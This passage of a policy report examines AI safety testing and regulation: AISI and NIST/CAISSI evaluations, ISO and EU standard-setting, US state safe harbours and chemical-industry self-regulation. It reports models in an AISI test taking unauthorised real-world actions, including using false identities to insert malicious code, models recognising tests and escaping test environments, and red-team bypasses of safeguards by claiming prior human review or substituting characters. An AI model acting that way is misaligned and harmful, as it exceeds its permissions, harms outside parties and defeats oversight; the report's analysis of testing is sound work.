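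A law can help with sampling, up to a point. Regulators could require developers to complete a minimum number of runs and state plainly what failure rate those runs can rule out. At the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on Zero Energy, 300 runs would cost about $50,000, which any frontier developer can afford. Three million would cost about $500 million. Many tests are far cheaper, but no legislature can sensibly demand proof that a model fails less than once in a million uses on long, complicated tasks.

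Tests that measure the wrong thing, and models that recognise when they are being tested, would be as much of a problem for a government assessor as for a company. AISI learned this in July while comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models. It had left the internet connected so that the models could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations, spread across 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, a model used false identities to try to add malicious code to a public software project, but a human volunteer refused to accept it.

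AISI found no evidence of real harm and shut the tests down within an hour of discovering the problem. But the activity had begun three days earlier. AISI had no monitoring designed for the test itself, and noticed only because its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. In some runs it had also set up the task wrongly, so that the task appeared impossible to the model without breaking the rules. AISI is a public body with no product to sell, yet it made much the same mistakes as OpenAI and Anthropic did that month. A law requiring government testing of every frontier model would give the government tester more chances to make them.

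The same law could at least give testers more time. Apollo had three days with Astra and could see the model's reasoning for two of them. Warner's July bill would give the NSA at least 21 days before release. That is long enough to vary the scenarios, repeat tests that gave surprising results and check whether the model had noticed it was being tested, but not to invent a test it could not recognise.

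## What NIST and its AI centre do

The American counterpart of AISI is a small centre inside NIST, the government's measurement agency. The centre tests frontier models before release if their developers agree. NIST also writes voluntary guidance for organisations and develops better ways to measure what AI systems do. NIST cannot order anyone to take a test, publish a result or withdraw a product.

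### A framework without a pass mark

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for any organisation that builds or uses AI, such as a hospital that wants a chatbot to answer patients' messages and pass the urgent ones to a nurse. The framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

To govern the chatbot, the hospital makes a named executive responsible for it, trains the staff who will work with it, and writes down how much risk the hospital will accept. To map the risks, the hospital works out who will use the chatbot and what could go wrong. For example, patients may write in Spanish, or describe a heart attack as a funny feeling in the arm. The company that supplies the underlying model may also change it without telling anyone.

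Next, to measure the risk, the hospital's nurses write 500 test messages, 100 of which describe emergencies, and count how many emergencies the chatbot fails to pass on. NIST wants tests to resemble real use and the hospital to record any risk it cannot measure. People who did not build the system should take part in the assessment, although they can be hospital employees. Finally, to manage the risk, the hospital decides whether to go ahead, deals with the worst problems first, prepares a way to switch the chatbot off, and monitors it after launch.

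If the chatbot misses four of the 100 emergencies, a hospital that had decided to accept a 5% miss rate would probably launch it, and one that had decided on 1% would not. Both would have followed the framework, because NIST does not tell organisations how much risk to tolerate. It does advise them to stop using a system that is causing severe harm or poses a catastrophic risk, but they have to judge when that is true.

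NIST has a good reason not to set a single pass mark, since none would suit both a hospital's chatbot and a shoe shop's. Regulators, malpractice lawyers and professional licences also keep a hospital's choices within reason. Larch, the imagined frontier developer, has far fewer of these constraints. It could appoint a responsible executive, list the ways its model might cause a disaster, test for each, and then accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe while still following NIST's guidance.

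In July 2024, NIST added a companion document for generative AI, known as a profile. It covers twelve risks, including confident false statements and help with biological weapons, and suggests more than 200 actions. A year later, in its AI action plan, the administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the main framework. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page the agency updated on 30 September 2026, still lists the framework and a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. Revising the framework as the action plan directs would probably affect the generative AI profile too, since its risks include environmental harm and the spread of false information.

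### Whether guidance changes what organisations do

The closest precedent is NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, first published in February 2014. It has a similar structure, with a set of functions to work through and no required score. The framework was voluntary, but the research firm Gartner estimated in 2015 that 30% of American organisations used it. In 2017 President Trump made it mandatory for federal agencies.

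There is much less evidence that the framework made anyone safer. In February 2020, six years after it was published, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that most of the agencies responsible for protecting critical infrastructure had no method for determining how far their sectors had adopted it. Organisations that the auditors interviewed described improvements, but the agencies had not collected evidence of sector-wide improvement, so the government could not show whether the framework had made power companies or hospitals harder to hack.

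The question is also hard to study because a company that adopts the framework has often just hired more security staff, so fewer break-ins at such companies would not prove that the framework prevented them. A better study would compare companies that adopted it for an outside reason, such as a large customer starting to require it, with similar companies whose customers did not.

AI standards have the same problem. In 2026, NIST published a report sketching a way to evaluate whether an AI standard meets its goals, which include promoting innovation, minimising harm and earning public trust. According to GovCIO's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards*, these standards often lack clear metrics, and the report proposes a "theory of change", a written chain of steps from an action to its intended result. For the hospital, the chain would start with NIST publishing its advice.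 Someone at the hospital would then read it, run a test they would otherwise have skipped, find the missed emergencies and fix the chatbot, and fewer patients would come to harm. Counting the organisations that "use" a framework checks only the first couple of steps. The sketch is a useful start, but it also suggests that there were few results to report in 2026.

NIST's guidance may still help some organisations. For example, a hospital that had never thought about switching its chatbot off may well be better prepared after reading it. But any proposal to replace a required assessment with the guidance relies on an effect that nobody has measured well.

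### Measuring AI systems

NIST has much more experience with measurement, which it has worked on for over 120 years. The hospital's test shows why this is useful. The chatbot missed 4% of the 100 emergencies in the test, but the hospital cares about future patients' messages, for which the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. The hospital that accepted a 5% miss rate therefore does not know whether its chatbot qualifies, and would need to test it on well over 1,000 emergency messages to be confident that it does.

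ExecutiveGov reports that NIST's statistical guidance distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions, and that the two need different calculations. A developer that reports only accuracy on the fixed set can make a small test look more conclusive than it is. The guidance also recommends a family of statistical models that can estimate uncertainty more precisely when the evaluator specifies them correctly.

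A larger sample would not help if the test measured the wrong thing, as Larch's virology exam did. NIST gives the example of claiming that a model is good at mathematical reasoning when the benchmark measured only how often it answered mathematics problems correctly.

Much of this work is still in draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until March 2026, acknowledged that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". In August NIST released a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), where TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method that helps organisations build their own evaluations instead of relying on one test for everybody.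 This suits the hospital but is less helpful to someone comparing two frontier developers, because each can build a different test.

On 24 November, NIST released the draft that bears most directly on catastrophic risk, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). It asks for comments on practices for measuring uplift, the extra ability a model gives its user. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's new term for AI.) Larch's biology test with two groups of novices measures uplift. If developers agreed on how to run such a test, an outsider could compare their results.

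The comment period closes on 22 February 2027, after Larch would have released its model, and the final version will come later still. Voluntary guidance goes through the same drafts and comment periods as government rules, which opponents of regulation say, with some reason, are written too slowly for AI.

Incidents can speed up this work. In October, a few months after models escaped from test environments at several organisations, NSA (2026) announced incident guidance written with NIST's centre and CISA, the agency that protects civilian networks. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, counts ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting such incidents. NIST had also held a workshop on the subject in May, before the worst of the incidents, with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop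 on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the agency's remaining tasks, including updating its general guidelines on responding to cyberattacks and clarifying who is responsible for what when a developer, a business customer and a user are all involved.

### The evaluation platform

In July 2026 a different part of NIST launched a public testing service called the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, or AITE. It is meant to prevent models from scoring well by remembering the answers, which can happen when a benchmark's questions are online and a developer trains a model on them, by accident or on purpose. NIST keeps AITE's test data private and runs each model on it in a closed environment.

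The service has two kinds of participant. Data providers bring a private dataset and a task for models to perform on it, and find out how well leading models do. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same tasks. The hospital, for example, could offer its 500 messages and get careful measurements of several models without running the tests itself. NIST (2026) plans to publish a leaderboard that names each model and gives its scores with their uncertainty.

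That is more openness than most AI testing offers, but the service is tiny so far. It started with three tests and the results of one model. According to NIST (2026), models analyse images from quantum science, genomics and public safety in the first tasks. The agency hopes to have hundreds of tasks in the last of four phases. The timing of the phases depends on its capacity and on how many people want to take part. NIST warns in its *FAQs* that a model's results on the current tasks may not carry over to new ones, and that a score is not an endorsement.

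AITE also measures how well models do useful work, and none of its first three tasks tests whether a model is dangerous. The same method could be used to test for some dangers, since secret questions about virology would be harder to train for than published ones. But developers would still choose which models to submit.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The centre that tests frontier models began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up within NIST after its 2023 executive order. In August 2024 the institute signed its first agreements with developers. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the institute access to major new models before and after release, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements with its British counterpart.

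In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced plans to turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) said the centre would remain within the agency. In late May Lutnick had described it as a place to ask whether a model was safe, adding that "we're not going to regulate it", as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The centre became the industry's main point of contact in government. It then renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk.

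On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) concluded that every major American frontier developer was taking part, but Meta was not among the five companies with agreements.

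NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that developers frequently hand over versions of their models with weaker safeguards, or none, for testing. This matters because testers learn little from a refusal about what the model could do for someone who got past it. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, which a private auditor would find difficult to arrange.

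In the autumn the centre got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It now concentrates on "demonstrable risks", and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The examples do not include a model escaping its developer's control, although the October guidance on incidents shows that the centre works on that too. The centre also assesses foreign models for hidden malicious behaviour, represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, and works with NIST staff to secure American dominance of international standards.

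### What the testing has changed

The centre's security work is the clearest evidence that it changes what companies do. In 2025 its researchers attacked ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer for its user. They combined ordinary software flaws with weaknesses in the AI, and used ChatGPT Agent to help find them. The complete attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day of learning about them.

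SecureWorld reports that Anthropic also patched weaknesses the centre had found. The centre had got past the company's safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by substituting characters in the text. CyberScoop likewise describes government researchers finding a range of previously unknown flaws in both companies' models. The centre therefore found flaws that some of the best security staff in the industry had missed.

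However, the companies badly wanted to fix these problems, because a flaw that lets a stranger take over a customer's AI agent is bad for business, and the repair took a day. A company would find it much harder to accept a finding that its new model gave novices real help with a pathogen and needed two more months of work. NIST says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", and its announcement mentions no power to delay a launch. The centre has published no case in which its findings held back a release, though there may have been one, since most of its evaluations are secret.

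The public has seen few of those evaluations. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In 2026 the centre published assessments of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro (evaluated in April) and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (released in June). Both have downloadable weights, so the centre could test them without permission. The centre then stopped publishing reports, and members of Congress began asking why in August. In late November the GLM-5.2 assessment was still the newest on the centre's page.

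There are reasons for some of this secrecy. A report that explained how to get a model to describe a nerve agent would be dangerous, and companies may share more when they know that rivals will not see the information. But the centre could, for instance, publish whether a model passed without disclosing the method.

Government purchasing might give the centre's findings more force. NIST lists an agreement for the centre to help the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, evaluate AI before purchase. Agencies could then refuse a contract to a developer whose AI did badly, without needing a new law.

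### Who the testers answer to

In October 2026 the White House moved to take more control of the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, says the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department, and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to White House decision-making on AI.

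The Associated Press reported in November that staff at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. According to the story, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre. It instead gave a general statement that pointed to the president's new AI task force and a report on risks he had commissioned from his science advisers.

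The centre is still formally part of NIST. The NSA's October announcement and NIST's pages in November both describe it that way, and NIST's director is also the centre's acting head. But an informal change in who gives instructions would not appear on an organisation chart, and Congress or a journalist would find it harder to trace than a formal transfer.

The centre is small but has many bosses. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year, including overheads, this budget would pay for 40 and leave nothing for computing, travel or anything else. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

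Its leadership has also been unstable. Collin Burns, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, became director in April 2026 but left after four days because White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. He had given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and nobody has held the post permanently since.

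A director's ties to a company under test are a legitimate concern in principle. But few people understand frontier models without having worked for a developer, and the usual remedies are to sell the shares and stay out of decisions about the former employer. Removing a director within days over one company's quarrel with the government is likely to make his successors consider which findings would be unwelcome. Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that the centre's findings could be altered or muted to please the industry, though there is no public evidence that anyone has altered a result.

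Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They may be right. Which view is more persuasive depends on what the centre is for, and it currently tries to do two jobs. If its job is to warn the president about dangerous models, it should be close to him, as intelligence agencies are. If customers, insurers and foreign governments are supposed to rely on its results, they need some assurance that nobody with a political interest can change them.

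The centre's promotional duties make this harder. If it found that the leading American model was dangerously good at designing toxins, publishing that finding would help European regulators justify the kind of rules the centre is supposed to oppose. Staff could still report honestly, and probably would want to, but publishing would conflict with their agency's goals.

The companies also have leverage over the centre, because it sees their unreleased models only with their agreement. A developer that disliked a report could send the next model later, allow less time with it, or keep its safeguards switched on. Even without a threat, testers who want to see the next model will notice that they could lose access if their report is harsh.

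Congress could reduce both kinds of dependence. Senator Warner's July bill would make access to models compulsory, but for the NSA rather than the centre. SecureWorld pointed out in May that the centre lacked permanent legal standing, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) includes a section on the centre, under a title on voluntary standards. Establishing the centre in statute would make it harder to abolish or rename, but would not by itself stop the White House from replacing a director or a developer from refusing a test.

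A rule on publication might do more for less money. The centre could commit to publishing a summary of every evaluation within, say, 60 days of a model's launch, leaving out only classified or dangerous material. Officials would then have to explain a missing report, whereas now they can say nothing. There is a real risk that companies would stop volunteering their models, but the British institute publishes findings on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, some of them unflattering, and both companies still let it test them.

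## How industry standards are written and gain legal force

Private committees write most of the world's technical standards. The best-known committees work under two bodies in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which share a committee on AI. The members of ISO and IEC are national bodies, one per country. Neither organization can require anyone to follow its standards, but a legislature, a customer or a judge sometimes can.

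### How a committee reaches agreement

Suppose Larch, the imagined developer, wants an international standard for testing whether a model helps novices grow dangerous viruses. Larch cannot propose one itself, so it has to persuade a national body or another authorised proposer. If the proposal succeeds, national bodies and approved outside organisations appoint experts to a working group, which writes the draft. The experts may work for companies, including Larch. They act in a personal capacity, and the national bodies cast the votes. The directives of ISO/IEC (2026) set out the stages:

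| Stage | What happens | Time allowed | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | National bodies vote on whether to start | 12 weeks, sometimes 8 | Two thirds of participating members that vote; usually at least four or five must supply experts |
| Preparation | The working group writes a draft | No fixed period | Consensus in the group |
| Committee | National bodies comment | 8 to 16 weeks per draft | Consensus, as judged by the committee's leaders |
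| Enquiry | National bodies vote and comment | 12 weeks | Two thirds of participating members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | National bodies vote on the final text | 6 weeks | The same as at enquiry |
| Publication | ISO or IEC corrects errors and publishes | Up to 6 weeks | No further vote |

Consensus means no important group keeps up its opposition on a substantive issue. The committee's leaders decide which groups count as important, and an objector has a right to be heard but no veto. A minority has more power in the later votes. If 30 countries vote, eight can block a standard that the other 22 support by voting against it and giving technical reasons.

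The standard voting and comment periods total 38 weeks, not counting the time spent writing and revising the draft. Committees can skip some steps, but they can also take much longer. A project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months is cancelled automatically, unless the committee gets an extension of up to a year. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, the company would release at least a dozen models during a three-year project, and a test designed for the first might be of very little use in assessing the last.

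When the market urgently needs a document, a committee can take a faster route and publish a "Publicly Available Specification" after a single eight-week ballot that needs only a simple majority. The committee can also adopt a text that an outside organisation has already published. If the big developers agreed on a virology test among themselves, they could probably turn it into an international document within months, though other countries' experts would have much less chance to improve it.

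### What a management certificate proves

The best-known AI standard from this system, ISO/IEC 42001, appeared in 2023. It is a management-system standard, so it covers how an organisation runs its AI work, whereas a performance standard would set a result that the product has to achieve. The organisation needs an AI policy, clear responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and regular reviews by senior managers. An outside certifier can check these and issue a certificate.

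Larch could earn the certificate with a dangerous model. Suppose it identifies the risk that customers will get past the model's biology safeguards, puts an executive in charge of it and runs 1,000 test attacks, of which 30 succeed. The executive accepts the risk because a repair would delay the launch, records the reasons and schedules another review in six months. A certifier might dislike the decision but find that Larch had followed its process. The same model would fail a performance standard that allowed only one successful attack in 1,000.

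The certificate still has some value, because a company without any such process might pass this year's test and never notice that next year's model fails it. Management standards also stay relevant for longer, since it will make sense to put somebody in charge of a risk whatever models can do in 2030. A slow committee can therefore keep a management standard current much more easily than a test of dangerous abilities. This is a problem for anyone who wants standards bodies to replace required assessment, because the standards these bodies are best suited to writing provide the least evidence about whether a model is safe.

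### The European method

The European Union has used private standards to carry out its product laws since 1985. Legislators set the essential requirements, and European standards bodies work out the technical details. For the AI Act those bodies are CEN and CENELEC, which set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021.

The European Commission described how standards gain legal force in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission requests a standard, CEN and CENELEC write it, and the Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a listed standard gets a "presumption of conformity", so the authorities treat it as meeting the legal requirements that the standard covers. A company may ignore the standard, but it must then show in some other way that it meets those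 requirements.

The Commission sometimes refuses a standard. It decided that ISO/IEC 42001 would not satisfy the Act's requirement for a quality management system, because the two had different objectives and different concepts of "risk". ISO's management standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's own goals, whereas the Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and rights. CEN and CENELEC therefore wrote a new standard, EN 18286. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* explains that "quality" in the new standard means compliance with the whole Act.

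The European standards are very late. The Commission asked for them in May 2023 and originally wanted them by April 2025. Smith blames the delay on the need for consensus in an unusually large and diverse committee, and on requests for standards where no established practice existed. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that passed its enquiry vote could skip the final vote, and the committee would deal with the comments in the next version.

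CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, the first standard to support the EU AI Act, only on 12 July 2026. The main duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, had been due to begin three weeks later. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything". The standard gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

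By then the EU had postponed the duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lists the late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems, a delay of 16 months, and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, a delay of 12 months. The Omnibus also lets more small companies meet the quality management requirement in a simplified way. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the Omnibus bans some further uses of AI and expands the enforcement role of the Commission's AI Office.

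Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that Brussels has only gained time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of companies, but people who want strict rules also have reason to worry, because the private committees' lateness helped delay the legal duty in Europe by a year or more, even though the committees did not replace it. The Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards fail. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to use this power but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. The Omnibus also asks for more standards to help companies whose products fall under both the AI Act and another product law.

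### The code of practice

Those standards concern high-risk systems. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties. No harmonised standard explains how to meet them, but a code of practice does. Independent experts appointed by the AI Office drafted it between autumn 2024 and July 2025, with comments from hundreds of companies, researchers and campaigners. The European Commission has endorsed the code, according to its *General FAQ*.

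A developer that signs the code's safety chapter promises to assess four dangers in particular: hacking, harmful manipulation, loss of control over the model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It must decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, bring in outside evaluators in many cases, and send the AI Office a report on the model. The developer still writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, much as it does under a voluntary framework, but it must justify them to a public authority that can ask for more information and impose fines.

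Signing the code is optional. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, but it still had the same duties and would have to show the AI Office another way of meeting them. Signing gives a developer less protection than following a harmonised standard would, because the developer can use the code to demonstrate compliance but is not automatically presumed to comply.

The code took about ten months to write, compared with more than three years for EN 18286. One likely reason is that its drafters had to consider comments but did not need consensus or the votes of national bodies. This suggests that a government can get detailed safety rules for frontier AI fairly quickly if it appoints the drafters and has a law that makes companies care about the result.

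### State safe harbours

A few American legislatures have tried to reward companies for following voluntary frameworks. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* took effect on 1 January 2026, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025). The Act bans certain deliberate misuses of AI, such as building a system intended to encourage suicide or discriminate unlawfully. One of its defences refers to NIST's profile for generative AI.

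Following the NIST profile gives a company a defence only if it also discovered its violation through an internal review. A company that discovered the violation through red-teaming or a customer complaint has a defence whether or not it follows the profile, so the reward for adopting the profile is quite small. The reward is smaller still because only the attorney general can sue under the Act, and companies first get 60 days to fix a problem. The penalty for a violation that a company cannot fix is between $80,000 and $200,000, which would be a very small sum for a frontier developer.

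The wording also gives organisations outside Texas some control over the defence. It refers to the "most recent version" of the profile, so NIST can alter the defence by revising the profile, without a vote by the Texas legislature. A company may also rely on another nationally or internationally recognised framework, which could probably include ISO/IEC 42001. A certificate that the European Commission judged unsuitable for its own law might therefore help a company in a Texas court, even if no official has compared the standard with the Texas Act.

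Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have given a defence to companies that followed NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001, but the state repealed this safe harbour before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the act's replacement on 14 May 2026. The new law begins on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Its requirements include telling people about automated decisions that affect them.

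Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* lists the provisions legislators removed, including the duty of reasonable care, the yearly impact assessments, the risk-management programmes and the defences. GLACIS, a vendor of AI compliance services, still recommends following the two frameworks as good practice. But once Colorado dropped the duty of care, companies had much less need for a safe harbour from liability for breaching it, and they lost most of the legal incentive the 2024 Act would have given them to follow the frameworks.

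### Buyers, banks and insurers

A contract can make a voluntary standard binding without a new statute. The Defense Department, for example, requires many contractors that handle sensitive information to follow a NIST security standard. This duty comes from the contract rather than from NIST, so a company that never sells to the department can ignore it. A contractor that falsely claims to comply can be sued under the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover triple damages. If federal agencies wrote AI standards into their contracts, those standards could have considerable force even if Congress left them voluntary.

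A bank could similarly require Larch to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, report incidents within a day and let the bank's auditors visit, because regulators expect banks to check the suppliers they depend on. If Larch broke these terms, the bank could end the contract or sue. An insurer could ask on its application form whether Larch follows a particular standard, and charge more if it does not.

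These arrangements mostly protect the people who sign them. The bank has little reason to pay for tests of whether the model helps people grow viruses, and if the model did help somebody start an epidemic, the victims usually could not sue over Larch's promise to the bank. If an insurer finds a serious lie on Larch's application, it may be able to cancel the policy, which would punish Larch but could also leave victims with less money to claim.

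Contract terms also depend on bargaining power. A federal department that spends billions can insist on its terms, but a small hospital that needs Larch's model will probably have to accept whatever Larch offers, including a clause that limits Larch's liability.

### What a judge makes of industry custom

Negligence law can apply to developers even if they have made no promises. It requires people to take reasonable care, and a judge or jury decides afterwards what that would have involved. A published standard is useful evidence for that decision. If most developers test for biological risks and one does not, an injured person's lawyer can argue that the omission was unreasonable.

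However, meeting the industry's standard is not a complete defence. In March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two barges off New Jersey. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver. Few tug owners supplied one at the time, so the owners could argue that they had followed common practice. Judge Learned Hand rejected that argument in 1932. He reasoned that a good radio cost little and could save a vessel, and that a whole industry might have been too slow to adopt it, so the courts ultimately had to decide what care required.

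Hand turned this kind of reasoning into a formula in a 1947 case about another barge. He suggested that omitting a precaution is negligent if its burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the loss *L*. In the earlier example, $100 million of testing would have prevented $500 million of expected harm, so Larch should have done it even if no rival had. Negligence law can therefore be stricter than any industry standard.

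Victims would still struggle to prove their case and collect damages. A judge would also hear the case only after the accident, too late to prevent the harm, which is the main purpose of a risk assessment.

Safe harbours can weaken the courts' check on industry standards. Under the *T.J. Hooper* rule, a court may decide that a practice shared by all the leading developers is careless. If a statute makes compliance with their shared standard a full defence, the court loses that power. Who writes a standard therefore matters more as its legal protection increases. California preserved the courts' power by making an audit to a recognised standard relevant to a lawsuit but not conclusive.

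### Who sits on the committees

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate European AI standard-setting. The Commission disputed this, citing a survey that JTC 21's own inclusiveness group launched in March 2025. The survey indicated that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts.

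That figure is less reliable than it sounds, because the Commission gave no breakdown or response rate, and an "independent" might be a consultant with corporate clients. The complaint had asked for consultants to name their clients for this reason. People outside the committee can't easily check, because its online platform shows only which national body appointed an expert. The Commission said it had no official statistics on how many experts worked for industry. Even a headcount would not measure industry's influence, since a company that pays three people to attend every meeting will probably shape a draft more than ten volunteers who come when they can.

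There is also evidence against the complaint. An association of small businesses chairs the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the inclusiveness group, and the main consumer body has experts in every working group. The EU pays for much of this through grants to the four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, workers and environmental groups, which together average about €4.2 million a year. But that money has to cover standards of every kind, from toys to lifts, and the Commission acknowledges that these organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

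Speeding up the work may make the imbalance worse. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that, under the October 2025 measures, JTC 21 was asked to let small groups of already active experts finish the drafts. This is a sensible way to meet a deadline, but it favours those who already had the resources to take part. Outsiders could still comment during the public enquiry. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman asked for more openness.

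The Commission's main reply to the complaint was that industry belongs at the centre of the process because technical standards need technical expertise and companies will use them. This is persuasive for questions of measurement, since Larch's engineers probably know better than any campaigner how to attack a model's safeguards 1,000 times in a way another laboratory could repeat. But it is a poor argument for letting Larch decide how many of those attacks may succeed. Strangers would bear most of the harm, and how much risk they should face is not a technical question on which Larch has special knowledge. A legislature could set that limit or delegate it to a public agency, and leave the committee to write the test.

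## What voluntary safety schemes achieved in other industries

Chemical companies, nuclear operators and aircraft makers have all done much of their own safety checking, with widely differing levels of government supervision. Researchers and official investigators have had decades to study the results, but AI is too new for a study that long.

### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans came to distrust the whole chemical industry. In October 1989 the industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt.

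The codes contained more than 100 practices but set no targets for results. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could meet the requirement to keep cutting waste by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress each year and sent the grades to the association. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had never expelled anyone.

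King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. American factories have to report their toxic emissions to the government, which gave the researchers data on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of the most toxic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They also compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

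Members improved no faster than non-members, and possibly more slowly. After the scheme began, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, and members' by only about two. Members also lagged on another measure, which ranked firms against similar ones, but that gap lost statistical significance when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms. The evidence that the scheme failed to speed up members' improvement is therefore stronger than the evidence that it slowed them down.

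The companies that joined were also dirtier than average for their line of business. King and Lenox suggest that membership can act as a "smoke screen", because a poor performer that adopts the same code as everyone else is harder to pick out. So far, the more careful AI developers have been the first to sign pledges, but that could change if customers come to expect developers to sign one, such as the White House Accord.

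*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) found a worse result in data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants outside the scheme. Because companies that join may differ from those that don't, the study estimated the effect of membership using influences on a firm's decision to join that should not have affected the plant being studied, such as the characteristics of the firm's other plants. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to roughly four years of that decline.

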